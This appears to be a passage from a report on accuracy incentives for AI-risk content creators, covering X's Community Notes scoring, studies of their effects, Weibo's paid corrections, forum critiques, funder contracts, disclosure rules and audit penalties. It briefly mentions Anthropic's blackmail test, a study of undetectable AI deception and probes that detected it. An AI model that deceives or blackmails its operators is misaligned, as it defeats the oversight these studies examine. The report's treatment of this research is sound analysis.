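The best-known calls for candour within AI safety are about understatement rather than exaggeration. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI safety company Conjecture, accuse colleagues of backing moderate measures in public while privately fearing something far worse. They argue that people who hide their real views can't find one another or act together. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that, in his experience, listeners take the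 danger more seriously when the speaker states it plainly and doesn't sound embarrassed.

The advice in both essays is to say what you believe, which rules out exaggerating the risk as well as playing it down. The evidence is mostly personal experience, and Soares in particular speaks to officials who have agreed to listen, whereas a TikTok creator first has to get people to stop scrolling. Candour is also a weaker standard than accuracy, because sincere people with extreme views can badly mislead an audience if they present a forecast as a fact.

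These writers tend to argue both that dishonesty is wrong and that it fails, but the two claims need different support. Showing that exaggeration fails requires measuring audiences, trust and what people do afterwards, and the answer may vary between a careful documentary and a twenty-second clip. One can argue that exaggeration is wrong even if it works, because viewers are deciding how to vote, what to study and how frightened to be for their children, and giving them a false picture takes away some of their control over those decisions.

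Exaggerating AI risk differs in important ways from overstating a fire to get people out of a building quickly, which a defender could cite as a justified deception. The person shouting can see the fire, everyone leaves by the same door, and the truth comes out within minutes. AI risk creators are asking the public to choose between policies over many years, on evidence that experts dispute, and viewers who misunderstand the danger may support the wrong remedy.

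A funder who bans exaggerated titles only because they supposedly perform worse has no reason to keep the ban if a false title beats the accurate one by 20% in a test. A funder who thinks it's wrong to mislead viewers would keep the ban and pay someone to write a better accurate title.

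## Community correction on platforms and forums

When neither the creator nor the funder corrects a misleading post, the audience can try. On X, users write community notes, which add short context to a post and are attached once the right mix of people rate them helpful. Facebook, Instagram and Threads have copied the idea. AI risk advocates also check one another less formally in the comments on forums where they discuss their work.

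### How X decides which notes to show

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. *Community Notes* (2025) explains that they can write their own after helping five notes reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful. When someone proposes a note on a post, other contributors rate the note, and X records each rating as 1, 0.5 or 0.

If X simply counted votes, whichever side had more raters could attach notes to its opponents' posts. X instead uses a bridging rule, which shows a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model behind the rule:

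Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's helpfulness, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's viewpoint. The model estimates every term from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics, so people who keep rating the same notes in the same way end up with similar viewpoints. When a rater's viewpoint matches the note's, the model predicts a high rating, so a high rating from that person adds little to the note's helpfulness. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that X limits each viewpoint to a single number to avoid fitting the model to noise, so every rater has a place on one line.

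X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several smaller tests. X labels a note "not helpful" if its helpfulness score is −0.08 or less, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes in between need more ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour and can change a note's status for two weeks.

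Suppose someone posts that an AI tried to kill a real employee, and two people propose notes. The overall mean is 0.3, and every rater has average leniency and a viewpoint score of either 0.8 (sceptical of AI risk) or −0.8 (worried about it). Each note gets 20 ratings, 18 of them "helpful".

| | "The employee was a character in a test." | "More lies from the AI doom lobby." |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics who rate it helpful | 9 of 10 | 18 of 18 |
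| Worried raters who rate it helpful | 9 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | 0.59 |
| Result | Shown | Not shown |

Both sides give the first note an average of 0.9, which is 0.6 above the mean. X then shrinks this 0.6 difference towards zero, as if the note had about nine extra ratings at the mean, so the score is 0.6 × 20 ÷ (20 + 9) = 0.41. The second note's ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.625 exactly, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1 for the sceptics and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0 for the others. After the same kind of adjustment, the second note fails on both helpfulness and viewpoint.

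The nine imaginary ratings stop X from publishing a note just because a few friends rated it helpful, but they also hold back good notes. After ten equally favourable ratings, the first note would score only 0.32, and it would need eight more to pass the 0.40 threshold. Even then, one more "helpful" from a very lenient person, whose usual rating is 0.7, would lower the score from just over 0.40 to just below it.

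Many notes never get the ratings they need. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that had met the other main requirements and found that a third would pass if further ratings resembled those they already had. Of the notes in that third that were at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

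### What a note does to a post

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from March to June 2023. They compared each post that received a note with an average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match the noted post's spread before its note arrived. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, noted posts got 46% fewer reposts, 44% fewer likes and 14% fewer views than expected. The published version, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, describes a check in which the researchers pretended that each note had arrived an hour early and found no effect in that hour.

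Notes cut reposts by 46% after they appear, but over a post's whole life reposts fell by only 11% and views by less than 6%, because about three-quarters of the reposts came before the note. Citing the 46% figure without the qualifier "after they appear" overstates the effect. A creator who is paid for views would hardly notice losing less than 6% of them.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, a larger study, estimated that reposts fall by 61% after a note appears. It covered different posts over a longer period and used difference-in-differences, which relies on stronger assumptions about how posts would have spread without a note. Its researchers also worried about lateness, since a helpful note takes 26 hours to appear on average. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut later reposts by about half, while those that took more than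 47 hours had very little effect.

Most posts never get a note. X shows about 9% of proposed notes, and in Slaughter and colleagues' sample, 17% of the posts with a proposed note ended up with a visible one. If those 17% were reposted about as much as the rest, notes prevented about 2% of all reposts of posts with a proposed note. The true figure may be higher, since popular posts probably attract more raters.

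A delay in adding a note might matter less for long videos. A post on X gets nearly all its views within two days, but a YouTube video can keep attracting viewers for months. A note added a day after Drew Spartz retitled his "murder" video could still have reached many of its viewers.

### What a note does to its author

A community note can limit a post without improving the user's later posts. In the Twitter experiment on corrected users, a stranger's reply did not change the quality of people's own tweets, and Chuai and colleagues found much the same with community notes on a larger scale. They followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, and compared 29,049 noted posts with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden. After a first note, the number of posts fell by 0.1%, with a margin of error of about 2.7%. Posts that an AI model judged misleading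 rose by an estimated 3.8%, which could be due to chance.

The results were less encouraging than the average for the quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand. These accounts posted 10.2% more after a note. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, though that increase was no longer statistically significant once Chuai and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The misleading share of their posts did not detectably change, so they seem to have posted more of everything.

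Defiance could explain why these accounts posted more, but the researchers couldn't see whether account holders had read the notes, or rule out that something else made them more active at the same time. They also had no data on accounts that had since closed or been suspended. The result is still awkward for funders, because a creator paid per post would earn more by reacting this way.

### Hard claims get fewer ratings

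Notes work best on errors that a volunteer can confirm quickly. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) asked 382 Americans how hard it would be to check each of 2,250 posts about vaccines on which someone had proposed a note between January 2024 and June 2025. Of the posts judged easiest to check, 9.3% had received a visible note, compared with 5.0% of those judged hardest.

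People proposed notes on claims that were hard to check just as often as on easy ones. But the best note on each of the hardest posts received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the best note on each of the easiest. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not change significantly, which suggests that raters skipped these notes rather than objected to them. Posts that were both hard to check and believable were the least likely to end up with notes, at 4.6%.

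The measure of difficulty was rough, because only two people judged each post and they agreed little more than chance would predict. Such noise usually shrinks a measured gap rather than creating one, so the real gap may be larger. Laziness could explain the gap, but notes on hard claims also contained fewer links and drew more complaints that they missed key points, so some probably deserved to fail.

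If the pattern holds for AI, community notes will catch false statements more often than omitted qualifiers. A rater can find out in a minute that the executive in Anthropic's blackmail test was fictional, but has to read about the test to know which qualifiers are missing from a post that cites only the "96%" figure.

### Notes drafted by AI

X now gets many of its Community Notes from software. In September 2025 it began letting outsiders connect AI programs that propose notes, which human contributors rate as usual. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes shown per day has since risen by 86%. One program, built by X's own Community Notes team, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 while using 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes from AI programs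 alone.

An outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), found less favorable results, with 13% of one AI writer's notes reaching helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes. But raters rejected only 1.1% of the AI notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The AI writer also tended to submit notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score regardless of its quality.

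X limits how many notes these programs can publish each day according to their hit rate, which is the share of a program's recent notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and one of 20% allows 500. Programs therefore have to do well before they can publish more, whereas a bonus per post rewards volume regardless of quality. A funder could likewise raise a creator's budget for new videos only after the old ones pass an audit. The audit should score accuracy rather than copy the hit rate, which a program can raise by choosing easy targets.

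Since February 2026, X's model Grok has also drafted notes and revised them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). This creates a conflict of interest when a post accuses Grok's maker or one of its rivals of recklessness. Human raters still decide whether a note appears, but they can only choose among the notes proposed.

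### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and switch to notes written by users. Contributors write anonymously, have 500 characters and must include a link (Meta, 2025). The company doesn't reduce the reach of a post with a note or penalise its author. Contributors also can't attach notes to advertisements, so they couldn't correct the paid advertising in a campaign such as Protect What's Human, although they could add a note to an ordinary post by one of its creators.

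Meta publishes about 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, considered the company's plan to expand Community Notes outside the United States. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* concluded that the delays and the small number of published notes raised "serious doubts" about how much the system could do against harmful misinformation. The Board had only limited data and did not evaluate how well notes had worked in the United States. In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), updated in June, Meta promised to consider the Board's criteria but named no countries or dates.

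Most of the known AI risk creators publish on YouTube and TikTok, which were still testing their own versions of community notes in November 2026. A creator on either platform is therefore much more likely to face a critical comment or a rival's video than a note.

### What happened when Weibo paid for corrections

Paying people to write corrections is one way to get more of them, and it also tests what happens when a platform pays for output. Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, lets users submit corrections, which its staff review. From 7 May 2025 it paid 5 to 50 yuan (about $0.70 to $7) for each approved correction. Only the first approved correction on a post earned money, and nobody could be paid for more than three a day.

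*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the 90 days after the change with a forecast based on the 90 days before it. Corrections were already becoming more common, so the forecast allowed for further growth.

| Daily average | Before | After | Forecast without payment | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +70.9% |
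| Corrections written | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +139.5% |
| Quality (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | About zero |
| Corrections displayed | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −16.5% |

Payment clearly produced more corrections, partly from new people and partly because each contributor wrote more. Quality matched the forecast, so paying for quantity didn't seem to make the work worse, but Weibo paid only for corrections that its reviewers had approved. The factory experiments also suggested that bonuses do less harm when workers know that someone is checking quality. A funder who pays for every published video, checked or not, can't expect the same result.

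The quality score is also a weak guide to accuracy. It is the average of an AI model's marks for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, so a well-written falsehood could score well. The result is compatible with a rise or fall of about a quarter of a point.

The extra work brought the public little benefit. The shortfall in displayed corrections could be chance, but there was no clear gain, and likes, comments and reposts per correction fell below the forecast. The researchers counted a correction as displayed only if it was still visible when they collected their data, so they missed any that had appeared and then vanished. By that count, 14% of the corrections written before the change were displayed, compared with 7% of those written after it. Paying writers did not fix whatever held the rest back, which may have been slow review, duplicates or deleted posts.

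The cap of three probably helped to keep quality up, since a hasty fourth correction earned nothing, but Weibo never ran the scheme without a cap, so its effect is unknown. Paying only for the first correction may lower quality, because it rewards speed. One contributor told the researchers that a correction took three to five times as long as an ordinary post, and compared submitting one to "buying a lottery ticket". Several had trouble learning why Weibo rejected their work. A fellowship that doubled its output without hiring another fact-checker would run into the same problem, because it would have more scripts to review in the same few hours.

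### Three arguments on the advocates' own forums

AI safety researchers and their supporters also correct one another on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Members of these forums often know the research, unlike most raters on X, but many agree with the conclusions of the videos they discuss.

A LessWrong reader criticized a Stephen Fry video about AI risk in a comment. The video showed a "70% chance of extinction", credited the estimate to two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and suggested that their calculations had probably drawn on the work of leading researchers. The reader objected that this misrepresents how chatbots work and that the prompts looked designed to produce frightening answers. One prompt asked for a blunt, short and entertaining reply. The video also cited an Anthropic study as showing that AI deception can be undetectable, but didn't mention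 later work in which a simple test of a model's internal activity detected it.

The reader also complained that forum members had only praised this video, but would have criticised an equally misleading one with the opposite message. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody posted such a video. Criticism did eventually appear on the forum, and another member questioned the video's claim about OpenAI and the military. The reader accepted that popular work involves trade-offs, didn't ask advocates to meet a scholar's standard, and declined to argue about whether the video should exist.

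The second argument was about money. Abramovitch ranked AI safety channels by quality-adjusted viewer minutes and credited Michaël Trazzi's short clips with 18 per dollar. Trazzi replied that the right figure was 389. Abramovitch had counted $24,000 of funding when Trazzi had used $8,000, which accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of about seven came from undercounted viewing.

Trazzi also found mistakes in other people's favor. The ranking gave the Future of Life Institute's podcast 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel. He estimated that the podcast itself had about 1 million. He also thought the ranking assumed viewers watched about three times more of each podcast than they did, and that some shows had bought part of their audience through advertising. He said he had seen a draft, warned that data was missing, and offered to help or to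 wait, but that Abramovitch had refused.

This scrutiny was effective, and it came from someone who had a grant to defend and the records to prove his case. Nobody had a similar stake in whether the clips were accurate. Trazzi's figure of 389 corrects the calculation but keeps Abramovitch's low rating of the clips' quality, which Trazzi disputed, so it is not an agreed value.

The third case, which had a much larger audience, was a video by the channel AI in Context about AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes human abilities. The video had 8.9 million views by the time the team posted a review of its first year to the Effective Altruism Forum. In the discussion, a reader listed caveats that the video had left out: the scenario depended heavily on its writers' judgement and relied on a disputed graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and critics thought that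 its forecasting model largely assumed its conclusion.

The reader also thought the video overstated agreement among experts, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level general intelligence. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a researcher can doubt that existing methods will suffice and still expect new ones soon. AI has also advanced so fast since then that the survey is a poor guide to what experts believe now. But viewers in 2025 needed to know that the forecast rested on judgement, whether or not it later came true.

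The team was open to criticism. It had consulted technical advisers before release, and its review linked to an earlier complaint that the video made no real argument. But the list of caveats appeared after most viewers had already watched the video, even later than a typical note on X, and on a website that few of them would ever visit.

### Scrutiny among people who agree

Each of these critics had a personal reason to look for mistakes, whether a sense of fairness, a grant, or doubts about the forecast. People seem to look hardest at claims they dislike. Wack and colleagues recount that early contributors to X's system mostly checked posts by their political opponents, although their notes were accurate. This bias does limited damage on X because each side has opponents. But on a forum where nearly everyone fears AI, alarming claims will have far fewer motivated critics than reassuring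 ones.

Voting can make this worse. A forum that ranks comments by approval would rank the two notes in the earlier example equally, since 18 of 20 people liked each, whereas a bridging rule would rank them differently. If both worried and sceptical readers found a criticism of an alarming video helpful, a bridging rule could also place it above an enthusiastic comment with more votes.

X's model would not work on such a forum without changes. Meta warns that places with less disagreement may get fewer notes, and a community of like-minded people is an extreme case. If 5% of members are sceptics, more than a third of comments with 20 votes will have no sceptic among the voters. The model might also separate raters by the wrong disagreement. It uses whatever divides them most, which on an AI safety forum could be whether to work at an AI company. People on both sides of that question might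 approve the same exaggeration about extinction. The Oversight Board has a similar concern about countries whose divisions don't fit on a single spectrum, where a misleading note could pass because the majority groups agree on it.

A small panel with members chosen in advance would avoid both problems. Suppose six members are worried about extinction and six are not, and a correction to a video appears only if at least four in each group find it helpful. If each member has an 80% chance of approving a fair correction, it will appear 81% of the time. If members of one group each have a 90% chance of approving a slanted correction and members of the other a 30% chance, it would win a simple majority of the twelve 70% of the time but appear under this rule only 7% of the time.

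The rule would approve the fair correction less often than a simple majority, which would have approved it 98% of the time. The rule would also block a correction that is true but unwelcome to one side. The panel would be most useful for errors that both sides can recognise once they see the source, such as an invented employee or a missing control run. Its members would need to be paid for the time they spend reading sources, because volunteers tend to skip the hardest claims. The corrections would also have to appear with the video so that its viewers could find them.

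## Rules that funders, sponsors and publishers can enforce

Funders can require creators to show corrections to their audience by writing that duty into the contract before paying, a power that a panel approving corrections doesn't have. Funders can also insist on a check before publication, and platforms can withhold advertising money afterwards. Hardly anyone has measured whether such rules make content more accurate, so most of the evidence is about how they work and what they cost.

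### Checking before publication

AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, has described its process in more detail than any other known AI risk channel. Its first long video covered the AI 2027 scenario and took about nine weeks to make. Its second took about 11 weeks and covered the time Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, called itself "MechaHitler". The team estimates that the first video took 450 staff hours and assumes the second took the same.

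Writing the script takes three or four weeks and limits how many videos the team can release. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers can leave more than 200 comments on it in each round of editing, and the advisers sign off before launch.

Michaël Trazzi's daily clips are at the other extreme. He wrote on Manifund that he planned to post them soon after an interview appeared, because the platforms' algorithms favour fresh material. Besides searching podcasts, he spent two or three hours a day on captions, subtitles, sound and uploading, but he did not mention checking what the speakers said.

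| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video | Trazzi's first four funded weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $160,000 | $174,000 | $8,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million | 5 million |
| Cost per 1,000 views | $18 | $64 | $1.60 |

People watched the AI 2027 video for more than nine minutes on average, so it cost 11 cents per hour of viewing. The clips cost far less per view, but they would match that hourly cost only if people watched each one for about 50 seconds.

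Checking also accounts for only part of AI in Context's costs. Much of the money went on studios, crew and props. About $110,000 of each total is an allowance for staff time, valued at more than $240 an hour. If staff time were valued at $50 an hour, the total for the AI 2027 video would be about $72,500.

Despite all this work, the AI 2027 video still drew the complaint that it left out important caveats. An adviser can approve every sentence in a script while the producers still decide what to emphasise. The channel's third video, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dealt with emphasis more directly. According to 80,000 Hours' announcement, the team interviewed people with a range of views on the book, including a member of Congress and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and the video covers where the team disagrees with the book. The announcement also named two technical advisers.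 This video took longer to make than the others.

Titles need a separate rule, because a channel may change them after everyone has approved the script. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes someone watching the figures almost continuously for the first few days after launch, running tests of about six hours and swapping titles. A funder could ask the advisers to approve ten titles before launch, then let the channel test any of them. This would take a few minutes, and it would have given an adviser the chance to object to the title "Literally Attempted Murder".

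### Publishing sources and corrections

Kurzgesagt, a German channel that makes animated science videos, says in *Our video process* that it consults experts on every video and prepares a source sheet to back up its claims. Kreuzer writes in *scicomm club* that one of the channel's outside fact-checkers receives the script with specific instructions, such as to check the translations on two pages. Narrow requests like these save an expert's time, but they work only if someone at the channel already knows which passages are doubtful.

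*How to Make a Kurzgesagt Video (in Just 1200 Hours)* reports the channel's estimate that each video takes about 1,200 hours. That includes the animation, so a small creator could copy the source sheet without needing the same budget. If a script makes five main claims and the creator kept notes, listing the passage that supports each one might take half an hour. For a video about the blackmail experiment, the sheet could cite Anthropic's description of the control runs.

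A source sheet makes it easier for critics to check a creator's claims, but it doesn't guarantee that the creator understood the source. It also doesn't help viewers who never open it. No experiment found so far has tested whether creators make fewer mistakes when they have to publish a source sheet.

Corrections are harder on YouTube than in a magazine because creators can't replace a video file. The science channel MinuteEarth says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it would have to delete a faulty video and upload it again, so it expects to do this only for a really egregious mistake and otherwise adds a note to the description. Adding a note takes almost no effort and preserves the video's views, but many viewers won't read it. A funder could require the creator to pin the correction as the top comment and mention it in the next video, and could pay for the time this takes.

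### Who controls a sponsored script

Commercial sponsorship contracts already cover much of what a funder would need. The International Trademark Association's *COBC Influencer Agreement Worksheet* prompts companies to settle how many pieces the creator must make, who provides any script and who approves it. *Top 10 Things to Always Include in Your Influencer Talent Agreement* (2025), from the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA, advises creators to write down the approval process and limit the number of edits a sponsor can request. A funder of AI risk content could use an approval clause to let its experts flag factual errors while leaving opinions and conclusions to the creator.

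The main groups in this field don't appear to have published their contracts, but some of their practices are public. ControlAI has sometimes helped to write what it sponsors. *RA x ControlAI video* (Writer, 2025) announces a film by the animation channel Rational Animations and credits the script to Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, and Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a long argument about extinction risk that Miotti had co-written. Miotti knew the source very well, but he was poorly placed to check the script independently because he was the sponsor and the text was partly his own.

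Hank Green's case shows that a creator can take ControlAI's money and still say publicly that he doubts its central claim. It is not known whether his contract protected his right to do so. In its public call for creators, the Future of Life Institute lists the subjects and formats it wants but doesn't say who approves the final script. Its grant agreements may be more specific.

Build American AI, on the opposite side, gave its creators sample messaging. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the client wanted creators to mention "why beating China is so important". Sample messaging leaves a creator more freedom than the finished script that Sabine Hossenfelder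 turned down, but neither arrangement, as reported, gives the creator time or money to check whether the claims are true.

A contract should state that the creator may disagree with the sponsor, in the video or afterwards, without losing the fee. Most brand agreements, however, let the sponsor end the deal and demand its money back if a creator harms the brand's image, according to the law firm Revision Legal. The firm finds these clauses are often too broad and advises creators to negotiate specific, objective triggers.

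A funder could use the same power much more narrowly, to enforce a duty to correct. If an independent checker found a false statement or an omitted qualifier, the creator would have, say, two days to publish a correction in an agreed place. The funder could reclaim the fee only if the creator refused. This would protect a creator who makes an honest mistake and would give the funder no power over one who merely criticises it.

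### Telling viewers who paid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, expects creators to disclose paid endorsements clearly. Tubefilter (2023), a trade site, reported that under the FTC's updated guidance, creators should not bury "#ad" among other hashtags. Tubefilter thought YouTube's on-screen label and a spoken disclosure should together be enough.

Federal disclosure rules may not cover a nonprofit that pays creators to make an argument about AI. Currant Social's *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content* says that the FTC's requirements cover only commercial content and that the Federal Election Commission has no disclosure requirement for creators of political content. Currant Social is a marketing agency, not a regulator, and some states have their own rules. State enforcement can be mild. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and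 the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reports that California's campaign watchdog investigated undisclosed posts by influencers paid by a candidate for governor, then closed the case without fines.

Many creators seem willing to hide that they are paid. In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), a sting operation before the US midterm elections, 35% of the TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. The offers were for election posts, but a creator can hide payment from an AI risk advocacy group just as easily.

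Partial disclosure also causes confusion. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called Build American AI's advertisements undisclosed. But IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reported that creators had labelled some posts in the campaign's first phase, which promoted American AI through lifestyle content. In the Urban Legend campaigns, Model Republic found that one website had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored, but most posts linking to promoted articles carried no label, so people who saw only those posts would not have known about the sponsorship.

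A contract can require more disclosure than the platform does. When a creator marks a video as containing paid promotion, YouTube shows a message for the first ten seconds (YouTube, *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*). The message discloses that the video contains a promotion, but not who paid or what the payer wants. A useful spoken disclosure might be "ControlAI paid for this video. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI and read the script before we filmed."

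Funders can also disclose payments themselves, so disclosure doesn't depend on the creator remembering to do it. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* gives the value of a two-year contract with the channel, €2,413,800. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, let Kurzgesagt's staff review the page before publishing it.

Disclosure probably doesn't reduce trust in a creator much, though the evidence is thin. BBB National Programs' *Lessons from NAD on Influencer Marketing and Consumer Trust* describes a survey in which the biggest reason people gave for distrusting influencers was failure to disclose a relationship with a brand. Most respondents weren't sure whether a tag such as "#ad" made an endorsement more or less trustworthy, and only 14.8% said more. These are opinions about ordinary advertising, and they don't show that disclosed videos are more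 accurate. Disclosure gives viewers a reason to check a claim, but that is of little help if they don't know how to check it.

### Pay rules on X and YouTube

X ties creators' pay to corrections. In October 2023 Elon Musk announced that posts with a community note would no longer earn a share of revenue, to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism" (Fortune, 2023). Under the *Original Content Rewards Program*, which replaced revenue sharing in September 2026, a post still earns nothing if it has a helpful community note, and posts with misleading content earn nothing either. Notes take about a day to appear on average and X pays every two weeks, so a note will usually arrive before the payment.

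The rule costs X little because volunteers do the checking, but it can affect only the few posts that receive a visible note. The programme also pays only for views by X's paying subscribers, who make up less than 1% of its users, according to Social Media Today. Creators whose money comes from grants or sponsors lose no income under the rule.

A note can even help a small account. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a research review, cites work by Wirtschafter and Majumder in which users who received notes often gained followers, particularly if they had few to begin with. The noted post would earn nothing, but the creator's later posts would reach more people. No study found so far has tested whether the threat of losing pay makes creators' posts more accurate.

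YouTube's rules concern originality more than truth. Under its "inauthentic content" policy, YouTube denies advertising money to channels that mass-produce videos from a template or read out text from websites. It can penalize the whole channel and may also withhold money already earned, which is a much stronger deterrent than losing the income from one post. Reviewers can't watch every video, so they may focus on a channel's newest and most popular ones, among other things. They also look at titles and thumbnails.

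YouTube explained the policy further in July 2026. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) lists three targets: repetitive template videos, emotionally manipulative videos made mainly for clicks, and AI-generated presenters who discuss sensitive subjects such as health or law. One of YouTube's examples of manipulation was videos about animals in distress being rescued. YouTube did not say whether a frightening video about AI could also count as manipulative, and a reviewer who applied the rule broadly might penalize an accurate warning because it was upsetting.

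A carefully researched video with an original script would pass most of these tests even if it made a false claim. YouTube's monetisation policies name "sensational or misleading" content as a sign of low quality, but in the section on videos made for children. YouTube also won't pay for clips with little added to them, even if the original creator gave permission, and X's new programme excludes posts that mainly compile other people's work. A clip-maker who depends on platform money therefore has a reason to add commentary, which could restore a missing qualifier or introduce a new mistake.

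Funders can limit volume more directly by capping the number of items they pay for, as Weibo did with corrections. A campaign that pays by the post could pay each creator for two posts a week and let them publish more without pay. The cap removes the reward for rushing a third post, but it doesn't give creators a reason to check the first two. It takes almost no work to enforce, since the funder only has to count posts.

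### How large a penalty has to be

Audits can cover what platforms ignore, and a funder needn't audit everything. Suppose an exaggerated title earns a creator G dollars more than an accurate one. The funder audits a share *a* of videos, an audit detects the exaggeration with probability *d*, and a creator who is caught loses F dollars. For a creator who cares only about money, exaggeration stops paying when

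F > G ÷ (a × d)

If exaggeration earns a creator $900 and the funder audits one video in five with perfect accuracy, the penalty must exceed $900 ÷ 0.2 = $4,500. If audits catch only 75% of exaggerations in the videos they check, it must exceed $900 ÷ (0.2 × 0.75) = $6,000. Both figures include any of the $900 the creator must repay.

Taking away the pay for an exaggerated video, as X does, is often too weak a penalty. Suppose the accurate version would have earned $1,000 and the exaggerated one earns $1,900. Exaggerating brings in an extra $900, while a 15% chance of losing the full $1,900 costs the creator $285 on average. The rule would deter this creator only if the chance of detection exceeded 47%.

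More auditing allows smaller penalties. At the earlier estimate of $100 an audit, auditing one video in five costs an average of $20 per published video. Auditing every video raises that average to $100 but lowers the necessary penalty from $6,000 to $1,200. The extra $80 is probably worth paying when creators earn $2,000 a week, since few of them could afford a $6,000 fine.

Auditors' mistakes are another reason to avoid large fines. If auditors check one video in five and wrongly fault 2% of the accurate ones they check, a $6,000 penalty costs honest creators an average of $24 per video. Most would pay nothing, but a few would lose three weeks' income. Allowing appeals to a second auditor would reduce this risk. A funder could also require only a correction for a creator's first failure, and reserve the fine for repeated failures or a refusal to correct.

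The penalty can be a loss of funding instead of a fine. A creator who loses a year's funding after a bad audit loses far more than $6,000. If each exaggerated video has a 15% chance of being detected, about four in five creators who make ten of them would be caught at least once.

The formula probably overstates how much punishment is necessary, because most people don't decide whether to be honest by weighing the likely gain against the likely penalty. Before the November 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a randomly chosen group of state legislators in nine US states, warning that their reputation and chances of re-election could suffer if fact-checkers caught them making questionable statements. Although they faced no fine, these legislators were substantially less likely than the others to receive a poor rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy questioned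 in public.

Few legislators in any group were caught, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Nyhan and Reifler also measured public criticism, not the accuracy of everything the legislators said. But the experiment tested a real threat on working legislators, so it is more relevant to creators than most survey experiments. The letters were effective partly because the legislators' states had active fact-checkers. AI risk creators seldom face fact-checkers, so a funder would have to hire auditors before sending a similar letter.

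### Paying people to find errors

A bounty pays outsiders for each mistake they find. The ERROR project at the University of Bern, for example, pays reviewers to search influential published scientific papers for errors, with a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the errors. It also pays the researchers whose work it examines, and it reviews a paper only if they agree to cooperate.

AI 2027 invited bets on its forecast and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Such prizes suit a forecast because nobody can prove it wrong in advance. A bounty for specific errors is better suited to a video about a published experiment, since a judge can compare the video with the paper.

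A bounty can also make careless work expensive. In the earlier invented example, a creator publishes 0.4 errors a week when making four videos and 2.6 when making six. If the funder used the creator's production budget to pay finders $200 for each confirmed error, and outsiders found every error, the bounties would cost $80 a week at four videos and $520 at six. The creator could then compare the $440 difference with the cost of more checking.

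Bounty hunters will look for the errors that pay best for their time. A flat $200 bounty would bring in dozens of reports of wrong dates and mispronounced names before anyone read an appendix to find a missing control run. The payment should depend on how badly the error misleads viewers, and reports of understatement should earn as much as reports of exaggeration. Someone also has to judge every submission, and a funder with one part-time judge could end up with a backlog like the one that may have delayed Weibo's paid corrections.

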